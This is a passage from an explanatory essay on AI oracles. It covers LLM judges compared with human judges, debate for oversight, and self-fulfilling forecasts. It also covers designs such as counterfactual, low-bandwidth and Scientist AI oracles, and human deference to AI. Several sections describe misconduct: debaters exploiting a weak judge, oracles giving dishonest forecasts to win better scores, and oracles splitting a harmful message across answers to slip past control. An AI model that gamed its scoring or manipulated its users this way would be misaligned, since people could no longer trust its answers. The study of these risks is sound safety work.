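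Very weak judges may do better when their advisers don't compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3% but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figures may not carry over to other pairs.

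*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people judge debates better than weak models do. That is encouraging for someone who listens to two oracles before making a decision, but less helpful for training, where developers need far more verdicts than people have time to give. In one of the paper's experiments, training debaters with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

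### The same appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

Courts have long relied on a kind of debate, and have never had an outcome to check their verdicts against. Legal scholars have instead tested judges with something close to a consistency check, in which they change one fact in a case and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's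 character, which was legally irrelevant. The judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character.

Spamann and Klöhn's later paper, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite.

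GPT-4o behaved like the students. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave it the same case and found that the precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not. They tried to make it act more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy, but this didn't work. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted for Posner and Saran and they lightly edited.

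In a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). That study gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a claim arising from a car accident. The judges had to choose which state's law applied. According to the French news report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a court in Wyoming should use the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a looser standard and uses the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

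GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic side. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. Not every language model follows the law strictly, though newer models seem to do better. Klerman and Spamann circulated their experiment as early as 2021, so GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of it, though this wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 did so badly.

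### Better judging or a different kind of judging

The simplest interpretation is that GPT-5 was a better judge. Being likeable doesn't strengthen a defendant's case on a point of law, so likeable and unpleasant defendants in the same legal position should get the same verdict. The judges in the war crimes experiment apparently accepted this, or at least none of them gave the defendant's character as a reason. If character influenced them anyway, the losing side had no chance to argue against it, and a higher court could not have seen the error in their written reasons.

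Posner and Saran disagree. They think human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also take GPT-4o's resemblance to the students as a clue that it did worse than the judges, since few people think students judge better than professionals (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025).

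That clue is fairly weak. Experienced judges are no doubt better than students at many things, but not every difference between them has to be an improvement. Judicial experience could teach someone to recognise when a rule is unjust, and also how to rationalise a first impression. The experiment can't distinguish these effects, because it shows only that the judges reacted to the defendant's character.

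The details of the cases give each side some support. Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately made the precedent weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have understood the law better than GPT-4o, which followed it. That would explain why the judges ignored the precedent, but not why they treated a likeable defendant differently. In the car accident case, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it, according to an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021). Careless judges would probably have made mistakes in both directions, so these judges seem more likely to have acted on a view about fairness. But Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that some of the judges made plain factual or legal errors (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

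A judge can also object to a rule without departing from it. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, says in her column with Rapoport that she follows binding law even when she dislikes the result, but may say so in a footnote and urge the higher court to reconsider. The footnote makes her moral judgement public, so others can dispute it. A language model could write such a footnote too, and it would be useful to know whether it objected to the right rules.

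Some objections to AI judges, like Weizenbaum's to computers in the courtroom, would apply even to a machine that was always right. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that legitimate legal interpretation takes more than putting words on a page, and that supporters of language models haven't explained what more the models can offer. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Such objections may be good reasons to keep human judges, but they aren't evidence that humans judge more accurately.

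Posner also worries that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but the same is true of people. The judges who favoured one defendant over the other explained their decisions in terms of precedent and policy.

Models differ when there is no agreed rule to follow. Christoph Engel and colleagues gave language models moral dilemmas presented as legal decisions, such as the trolley problem, in which one can save several people by sacrificing one. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) quotes their results. GPT-4 chose whatever had the best consequences and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties instead. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but didn't balance duties against consequences when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants. That makes Claude the best of these models for a legislature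 that wants courts to reflect the public's convictions, but agreeing most with people doesn't show that its decisions are right.

Debate would help with part of this, because if a model misquoted a precedent, its opponent could point out the error and the judge could look it up. But if two models argued over whether mercy has any place in an appeal, both might be honest, and the judge couldn't settle the question by catching a lie.

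A better test of the judges' supposed wisdom might use old precedents, including some that courts later overruled as unjust and others that they kept. If experienced judges know when to depart from a rule, they should depart more often from the precedents that courts later overruled. Researchers could compare them with students and language models on the same cases. They would have to disguise the cases well, because a model's training data might include the later rulings.

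## When an oracle's answer changes the outcome it describes

Scoring rules, consistency checks and debates all assume that the oracle's answer doesn't change the facts. This holds for a sum or a past event, but often fails for a forecast that people read in time to act on it. An oracle only answers questions, but its answers can have the effects of actions. If a newspaper prints its warning about a bank, for example, customers may rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and his best-known example was a sound bank that failed because of a rumour that it was about to fail. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a predicted traffic jam doesn't happen because enough drivers believe the forecast and avoid the road.

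### How a false report can earn a better score

Suppose a theatre must raise a large sum by the end of the year or close, and the local paper publishes an oracle's estimate of its chances. Donors give more readily to an appeal that they expect to succeed. If the oracle reports probability $p$, the true chance becomes

$$q = 0.3 + 0.5p.$$

A report of 30% would make the true chance 45%, and a report of 90% would make it 75%. Only a report of 60% would still be correct after people read it, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Mathematicians call such a report a fixed point. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one fixed point exists whenever small changes in the report cause only small changes in the true chance.

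Now suppose that the oracle's aim is to minimise its expected Brier score, $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$. Putting in the formula for $q$ reduces it to

$$0.3 - 0.1p.$$

The honest report of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. A report of 100% makes the true chance 80% and has a better expected score, 0.20. The oracle would therefore report that the theatre was certain to survive, even though it had a one in five chance of closing.

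Reporting 100% improves the oracle's score because nearly certain events are easier to forecast. It cuts the part of the score that comes from the event's own uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16, and adds only 0.04 for inaccuracy. This doesn't depend on the oracle wanting to save theatres. If a less popular theatre's chance were 0.1 + 0.5$p$, the honest report would be 20%, but the best-scoring report would be 0%, cutting the theatre's true chance to 10%.

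### How far the best-scoring report can stray

The theatre is a typical case, according to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). The paper proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is dishonest in some situations, even though an honest one exists. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never honest.

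The dishonesty has a limit, however. Suppose that each percentage point in the report moves the true chance by at most $\alpha$ points. For a yes-or-no question with the Brier score, the best-scoring report then misses the truth by at most

$$\alpha\,\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the theatre example, the error can reach 25 percentage points. If $\alpha$ were only 0.1 and the honest report were 80%, the best-scoring report would be about 84%. An oracle that few people consult would therefore have little incentive to misreport, but the incentive would grow with its audience.

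Oesterheld and colleagues show that a better scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions, if the oracle's influence has a known limit. But the rule must punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, such as which of three parties will win an election, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average error under the Brier score was roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven.

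These results apply to an oracle that allows for its own influence when it minimises its score, and a model needn't do that. A model trained only on old data learns from events that its forecasts could not have affected. If developers also train it on events that its forecasts did affect, the result depends on the training method. They could take each outcome as given and move the forecast towards it. If the oracle reported 30% for the theatre, the true chance would be 45%. If it then reported 45%, the true chance would be 52.5%, and its reports would approach the honest 60%. But if developers tried many versions of the oracle and kept whichever had scored best, they would tend to keep the one that reported 100%. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, reports something similar. Simple learning systems began to exploit their influence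 over their own future data once an outer process selected among them.

### Three honest answers about a bank

Honesty alone doesn't determine what to report if several answers are self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. If the paper publishes probability $p$, the true chance becomes

$$p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

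Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published, but 60% is a tipping point. If the paper kept revising its forecast to match the new true chance, an initial published forecast of 55% would drift down to 10%, and one of 65% would climb to 90%.

The bank's customers would much prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance, but the two answers have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. An oracle that minimised its expected score would instead report 100%, which would make the true chance of a run about 95% and give an expected score of 0.054.

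Something has to select among the honest answers. An honest answer that lies between two others never scores best, so selecting by the scoring rule would give 10% or 90%, for reasons unrelated to the bank. If developers train the model by moving its forecasts towards the outcomes, the answer it gives depends on where the forecasts started. The newspaper's editor could choose 10% instead, which seems the best of these options. But the editor would then be deciding whether the bank survives, and could do so only if the oracle disclosed all three answers.

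### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One way to stop an oracle from exploiting its influence is to make sure it gains nothing from doing so. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is extremely capable and would manipulate its users if this raised its reward. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

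After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer, say one time in a hundred. An automatic system then waits for the event and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. The other 99 times, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do they read what it wrote. The answer can affect the reward only if it stays hidden, so the oracle's best policy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. If $F$ is the quantity in question, it reports

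$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid \text{answer unread}).$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts. But if it correctly forecast 6 on that basis and people then read the forecast, the company actually made 7.8, so the forecast was too low. A forecast of 10.5 would have matched the actual profit after people read it.

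The design gives up a lot of feedback. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the oracle needs 50,000 questions to learn from 500 scored answers. A machine must also be able to check each hidden answer later. If doctors asked whether a treatment works, they would have to test it even when the answer stayed hidden. They also could not put the same question to a second oracle when the first oracle's answer was hidden. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer could again influence the outcome being forecast.

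*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that partly avoids this drawback. Answers go unread only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users can read every real answer.

Heitzig (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong situation. If the theatre's chance were 40% without any published forecast, the counterfactual oracle would report 40%, but donors' reactions to that report would raise the true chance to 50%.

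The objection is strong in the theatre example but weak for warnings. Suppose the chance of a measles outbreak is 90% if nobody hears a warning, and falls by 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point in the published forecast. The self-consistent report is 50%. A counterfactual oracle would report 90%, and the vaccinations that followed would cut the true chance to 18%. The forecast would look badly wrong afterwards, but people who ask about a danger usually want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

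A warning could still mislead if the unread case were unusual. For example, if a newspaper printed a forecast about a bank every day and then left it out one day, customers might be alarmed by its absence. An oracle that accurately forecast the unread case would include the effects of that alarm, even though it would never occur on an ordinary day when the newspaper printed the forecast.

### Choosing from a short list

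Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick an answer from a list that people have written and judged safe. An answer picked from 1,024 options carries 10 bits of information, because $2^{10} = 1024$. A 300-character message in English carries about 300 bits, at roughly one bit per character, so it offers far more room for manipulation.

People read every answer from this oracle, and its reward depends on what happens next. If it has to pick which of 1,000 companies' shares will rise most in the coming week, the reward could run from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst. The answer doesn't have to be objectively checkable. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the funder thought its choice turned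 out. The design therefore suits some questions of judgement that a counterfactual oracle couldn't handle, because no machine could score the hidden answers.

But a short answer can still change the outcome. If investors trust the oracle, the shares it names will rise because it named them, and the oracle may do best by naming a company whose price is easy to move. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design only for questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Asking which road will be emptiest tomorrow doesn't qualify, because drivers would fill whichever road the oracle named.

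The limit on information is also easy to undermine. Suppose people consider a 5-bit answer safe, which allows 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. Each oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a message over many questions.

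The list may be the greatest drawback for anyone who hopes for superhuman judgement. In 1980, specialists listing possible causes of stomach ulcers would probably have left out bacteria. An oracle restricted to their list could have done no better than the best answer on it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs are meant to manage an oracle that would influence people if that increased its reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose building one with no goals. Their system, Scientist AI, would have one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, for example about an election, it could make its predictions in a simulated world where the AI doesn't exist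 or doesn't affect anything.

This resembles the counterfactual oracle without the hidden answers, and Heitzig's objection applies here too, because voters who have read the forecast don't live in the simulated world. Scientist AI could also use another copy of the system as a guardrail, to withhold any answer whose influence would violate ethical guidelines. That might work for a single election forecast. But if a newspaper's oracle went silent only when its forecast could start a bank run, the bank's customers would soon learn to treat silence as a warning.

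*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the plan, in which the system can take account of the effects of its answers. The work is divided between a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, ordinary code that decides what to release. The Predictor can estimate the chance of a bank run if the newspaper publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, but it is "disinterested", meaning that training gives it no incentive to influence which figure the newspaper publishes. The Scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can inspect. One possible rule is to release the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted harm, which for the bank would presumably be 10%. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest to being self-consistent.

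Under this arrangement, someone still chooses between calm and a bank run, but they make the choice in advance and in writing. That seems better than leaving it to a scoring rule.

To keep the Predictor disinterested, developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never adjust or select it based on what happened after people read its answers. They would also record most text as a claim that somebody made. A page from the Flat Earth Society would count as evidence of what the society says, and the Predictor would have to work out separately whether its claims were true. This should make the Predictor less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

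The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. Call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of some serious harm above a set threshold. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the training target equally well, before training favours any of them. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Then

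$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous ($R$) and training made dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times more common ($C$), the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured $R$ or $C$, and the bound is reassuring only if their product is small.

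The guarantee also leaves out a lot, including honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between Predictors. Training would be expensive because the design rules out starting from an existing language model. Nobody has yet specified a complete method for labelling the data.

Taken strictly, the ban on using later outcomes would also limit testing, because developers couldn't choose between two versions by comparing their records on published forecasts. They would have to rely on data they already had, which brings back the problems of backtesting. This matters less for questions that a forecast can't affect, such as the date of an eclipse, but people seldom need an oracle's judgement for those.

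### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, since people ask in order to act on what they learn. He worries that an oracle with several self-consistent answers has to pick one. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Any of three answers, 10%, 80% or 90%, would be accurate once the investors reacted to it. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion.

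Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly those chances that could result if people took any part of it and acted on that part. A weaker rule would require only that the true chance lie inside the set after people have read it. Both {10%} and {90%} satisfy that rule, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, and the useless answer "between 0 and 100%" satisfies it too. Many sets may meet Heitzig's condition, but a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one.

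The oracle can find the set step by step, starting from what would happen if it refused to answer. In the theatre example, the chance without a forecast was 40%. Reporting 40% would raise the chance to 50%, reporting 50% would raise it to 55%, and further steps would approach 60%. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, and people never react to a range more strongly than they would to some single figure within it, the answer is "40% to 60%", from the chance without a forecast to the self-consistent one. If people's reactions made no difference, the range would shrink to a single probability.

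The oracle's answer about the bank depends on how likely a run would be without a forecast. If that chance were 20%, the oracle would report 10% to 20%. If it were 70%, the oracle would report 70% to 90%, and the customers would never hear that a calmer outcome was just as self-consistent.

The same thing happens to the founder. In Heitzig's calculation, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, and ambiguous answers unsettle everyone involved. The smallest set then covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every self-consistent figure, but its range of 10% to 90% would tell the founder very little. He leaves open which rule is better. Neither rule lets the oracle choose its answer, but whoever picks the rule decides whether the founder hears about the optimistic outcomes.

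Finding the set is also difficult in practice, because the oracle has to estimate how people would react to many reports that it will never make. Only its estimate for the report it does make can be checked against what happens.

### Whether oracles stay oracles

All these designs assume that people will keep using the system only to answer questions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that researchers worried about AI had paid too little attention to systems used this way. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but does nothing to make anyone follow it. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky thought a far more capable system could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose, then show people the action, its likely consequences and the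 alternatives.

Yudkowsky replied that routes are unusually easy to judge because drivers care mainly about a few things, such as time and distance. A plan to cure a disease could have thousands of consequences, and the software would have to select which ones to show. To select well, it would need a model of what people care about, and building one is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

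Self-fulfilling forecasts add some support for Yudkowsky's side. If every driver in a city follows the same map software, its routes determine where the traffic goes, even though it doesn't drive any of the cars. Karnofsky's case remains good for questions where users can check the answer and few people act on it at once, but it is weaker for an oracle that a whole country consults about its banks.

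The essayist Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools were safe, users would prefer agents, which act without waiting for a person to read and approve each step. A trading firm whose staff approved every trade would lose money to one whose software traded in milliseconds. He also expected agents to give better answers, because a system that chooses which data to look at and how to use its computing time can learn more than one limited to what people give it.

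Events have mostly matched what Gwern expected. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents. Even systems that produce only an answer now often take many small actions to reach it. Cassi's forecasting system writes its own search queries, and OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful system may need to act, but they would put the part that acts in the Scaffold, as separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check each proposed action for harm. A research system could then choose its own searches without giving the Predictor any goals. This addresses Gwern's point about better answers fairly well, provided that the separation doesn't reduce accuracy too much. It does less to address competition, because a firm in a hurry could leave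 out the checks.

Code that people can inspect may also reveal little about what a system will do. A short program could query the Predictor to find which of 1,000 plans was most likely to double a company's profits, then carry out that plan. The program would be easy to read, but the danger would be in the plan. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, so the company would depend on the guardrail to reject a harmful plan. The guardrail could do that only if the Predictor predicted the harm, even when its data contained little about that kind of harm.

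## When people should defer to an oracle, and what happens when they do

Whatever safeguards an oracle has, its reader still has to decide whether to believe its answer. Philosophers studied this problem for human advisers long before language models existed. They ask when people should defer to a source and what makes it an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose word gives others good reason to believe something in place of their own reasoning.

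### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge what they say. The novice can look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each one, their qualifications, any interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

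Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A novice who can't check an argument's premises may end up judging who answers objections more smoothly. Agreement among many experts means little if the others are only repeating what one of them said. Goldman pointed out that novices can sometimes check an expert's past record themselves, because some claims become easy to check later. For example, people who can't verify an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

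An oracle's past record is probably the best evidence most users have of whether to trust it. Other models may agree with it because they learned from much the same text, and training on human approval tends to produce fluent arguments whether or not they are sound. But only some questions have answers that can later be checked, as a predicted eclipse can. Someone who asks whether a will is fair has to fall back on the oracle's arguments.

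### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this idea, called preemption, to Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority.

The main argument for preemption is that people who mix in their own judgement will be right less often. Suppose an oracle answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a user 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the oracle will be right on 27 of those and the user on 7. A user who always adopts the oracle's answer is right 90% of the time. If she kept her own answer in one disagreement out of five, choosing which ones by hunches no better than chance, she would be right only 86% of the time.

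The same figures also show what she loses by discarding her own view. The probability that the oracle is right is

$$\frac{0.63}{0.63+0.03}\approx 95\%\ \text{if they agree},\qquad \frac{0.27}{0.27+0.07}\approx 79\%\ \text{if they disagree}.$$

Someone who replaced her own reasons would be 90% confident in both cases. She should adopt the oracle's answer either way, but a one in five chance of a mistake could justify a second opinion before surgery.

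Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for AI. He thinks that an impressive record can make an AI seem infallible, so that users assume it has already considered whatever they know. Its answers may also lack the hesitation that reveals a human expert's doubts. He adds that a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons. Language models fit this description less well than the opaque image-reading systems he mostly has in mind, because their answers can include doubts and reasons, though those reasons don't always describe how the model reached the answer.

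Lange says people should defer to an oracle unless the question lies outside the field where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have information that the AI plausibly didn't consider. Under the last exception, a doctor who notices that the chart belongs to another patient should ignore an AI diagnosis based on it.

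In practice this differs from preemption less than one might expect. Zagzebski's view also lets a patient stop treating a doctor as an authority if the doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The real difference is the exception for information the AI may have missed. People can abuse this exception, because anyone who dislikes an answer can think of something the oracle might have overlooked. In the Michigan study, a model's forecasts got worse when experienced people's judgement was added to them. Lange suggests giving the AI the extra information and asking again. That seems the best test available, although a sycophantic model might change its answer just to agree with the user.

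### Whether a machine can be an authority

Many philosophers define an epistemic authority as someone who knows or understands much more than a novice, but it is unclear whether a language model knows anything. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) concludes that even a very accurate AI system can't have genuine expertise, and rejects the view that people would be obliged to rely on it. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that the definition should change to include such systems. Lange agrees, because some AI systems already seem to do what an authority does.

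In 2026, Boisseau criticized the analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They add that an AI might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Majszak and Sartori's position seems right, since people can rely on accurate answers about medicines whether or not the oracle understands pharmacology. But people expect more than accurate answers from an expert. A good doctor also tells patients when they have asked the wrong question. People would be right to believe a system that answered every question accurately, but they could still come to harm if it never told them they were asking the wrong one.

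### Autonomy, moral understanding and accountability

Some objections to deference would apply even to an oracle with a perfect record. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant mocked the convenience of having a book to understand for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet. On this view, people who let others think for them fail to govern their own lives. Zagzebski replies that self-government supports deference, because anyone who reflects honestly on their own abilities will find that other people are more reliable on many subjects. This reply is convincing for a drug dose but less so for a career, where part of the point may be that the person chose it.

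Moral questions raise a further problem. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills described a woman who enjoys meat and accepts a trustworthy friend's word that eating it is wrong, without thinking about why. Even if the friend is right, the woman lacks moral understanding, because she can't explain her belief or apply the reasons to a new case, such as eating oysters. Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that sensible people often take moral advice, for instance when they suspect that self-interest is clouding their judgement.

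An oracle could also explain its moral advice, and a user who followed the explanation might gain the understanding that Hills wants. The harder problem is that there is no record of whether an oracle's past moral advice was right, so the argument from past record can't support deferring to it. Raters have preferred GPT-4o's ethical advice to a philosopher's, but no later event showed whose advice was right.

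The accountability objection is that someone must answer for a decision that harms people, and a machine can't. If a court wrongly jails a man on an oracle's advice, he can't cross-examine the oracle or have it struck off. One reply is that a hospital or a developer can be held liable, as they already are for faulty equipment. Requiring a human signature may not help much, because people can take the blame for automated systems they barely control, as Madeleine Elish showed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A doctor who overrules a more accurate oracle should presumably answer for that as well.

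Lange adds a reason for human control that doesn't depend on blame. Somebody has to notice when one of his four exceptions applies, and experiments can test whether people do.

### Adopting wrong answers

Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better at monitoring.

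Shaw and Nave (2026) found something similar with a chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call it cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. This differs from using a calculator for one sum while keeping control of the problem.

Their participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to the rest, each with a short explanation.

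In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because the wrong answers were ones that many people would have thought of unaided. The fall of about 14 points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Nor do the results show that it was foolish to defer. Suppose the assistant had been right on a share $r$ of the puzzles and people had treated its answers in the same way. They would have done as well as people working alone if

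$$31.5+(71.0-31.5)\,r=45.8,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.36$. Any assistant that was right more often than that would have improved their scores, and GPT-4o would probably have solved most of these puzzles without the hidden instructions.

People were worryingly bad at telling good advice from bad. They rejected only 20% of the wrong answers, although the puzzles were short enough to check with a little arithmetic. The assistant also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, while their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, rose by about 5. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

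In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Their accuracy was still only 45.5% when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they did without it. Because these participants got both money and feedback, we can't tell how much each helped. If the improvement came mostly from the feedback, the result isn't very reassuring about questions of judgement, where people often get no feedback.

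It would also be useful to know whether people surrender more to a machine that seems human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

### Failing to use right answers

People can also get too little from a good oracle. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide what to do about their symptoms, with choices ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant imagined being in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Some had to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally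 would, mostly an internet search.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

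The transcripts show why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, and when they didn't, it was often because the user had left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, more than half of users apparently failed to include one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

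The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

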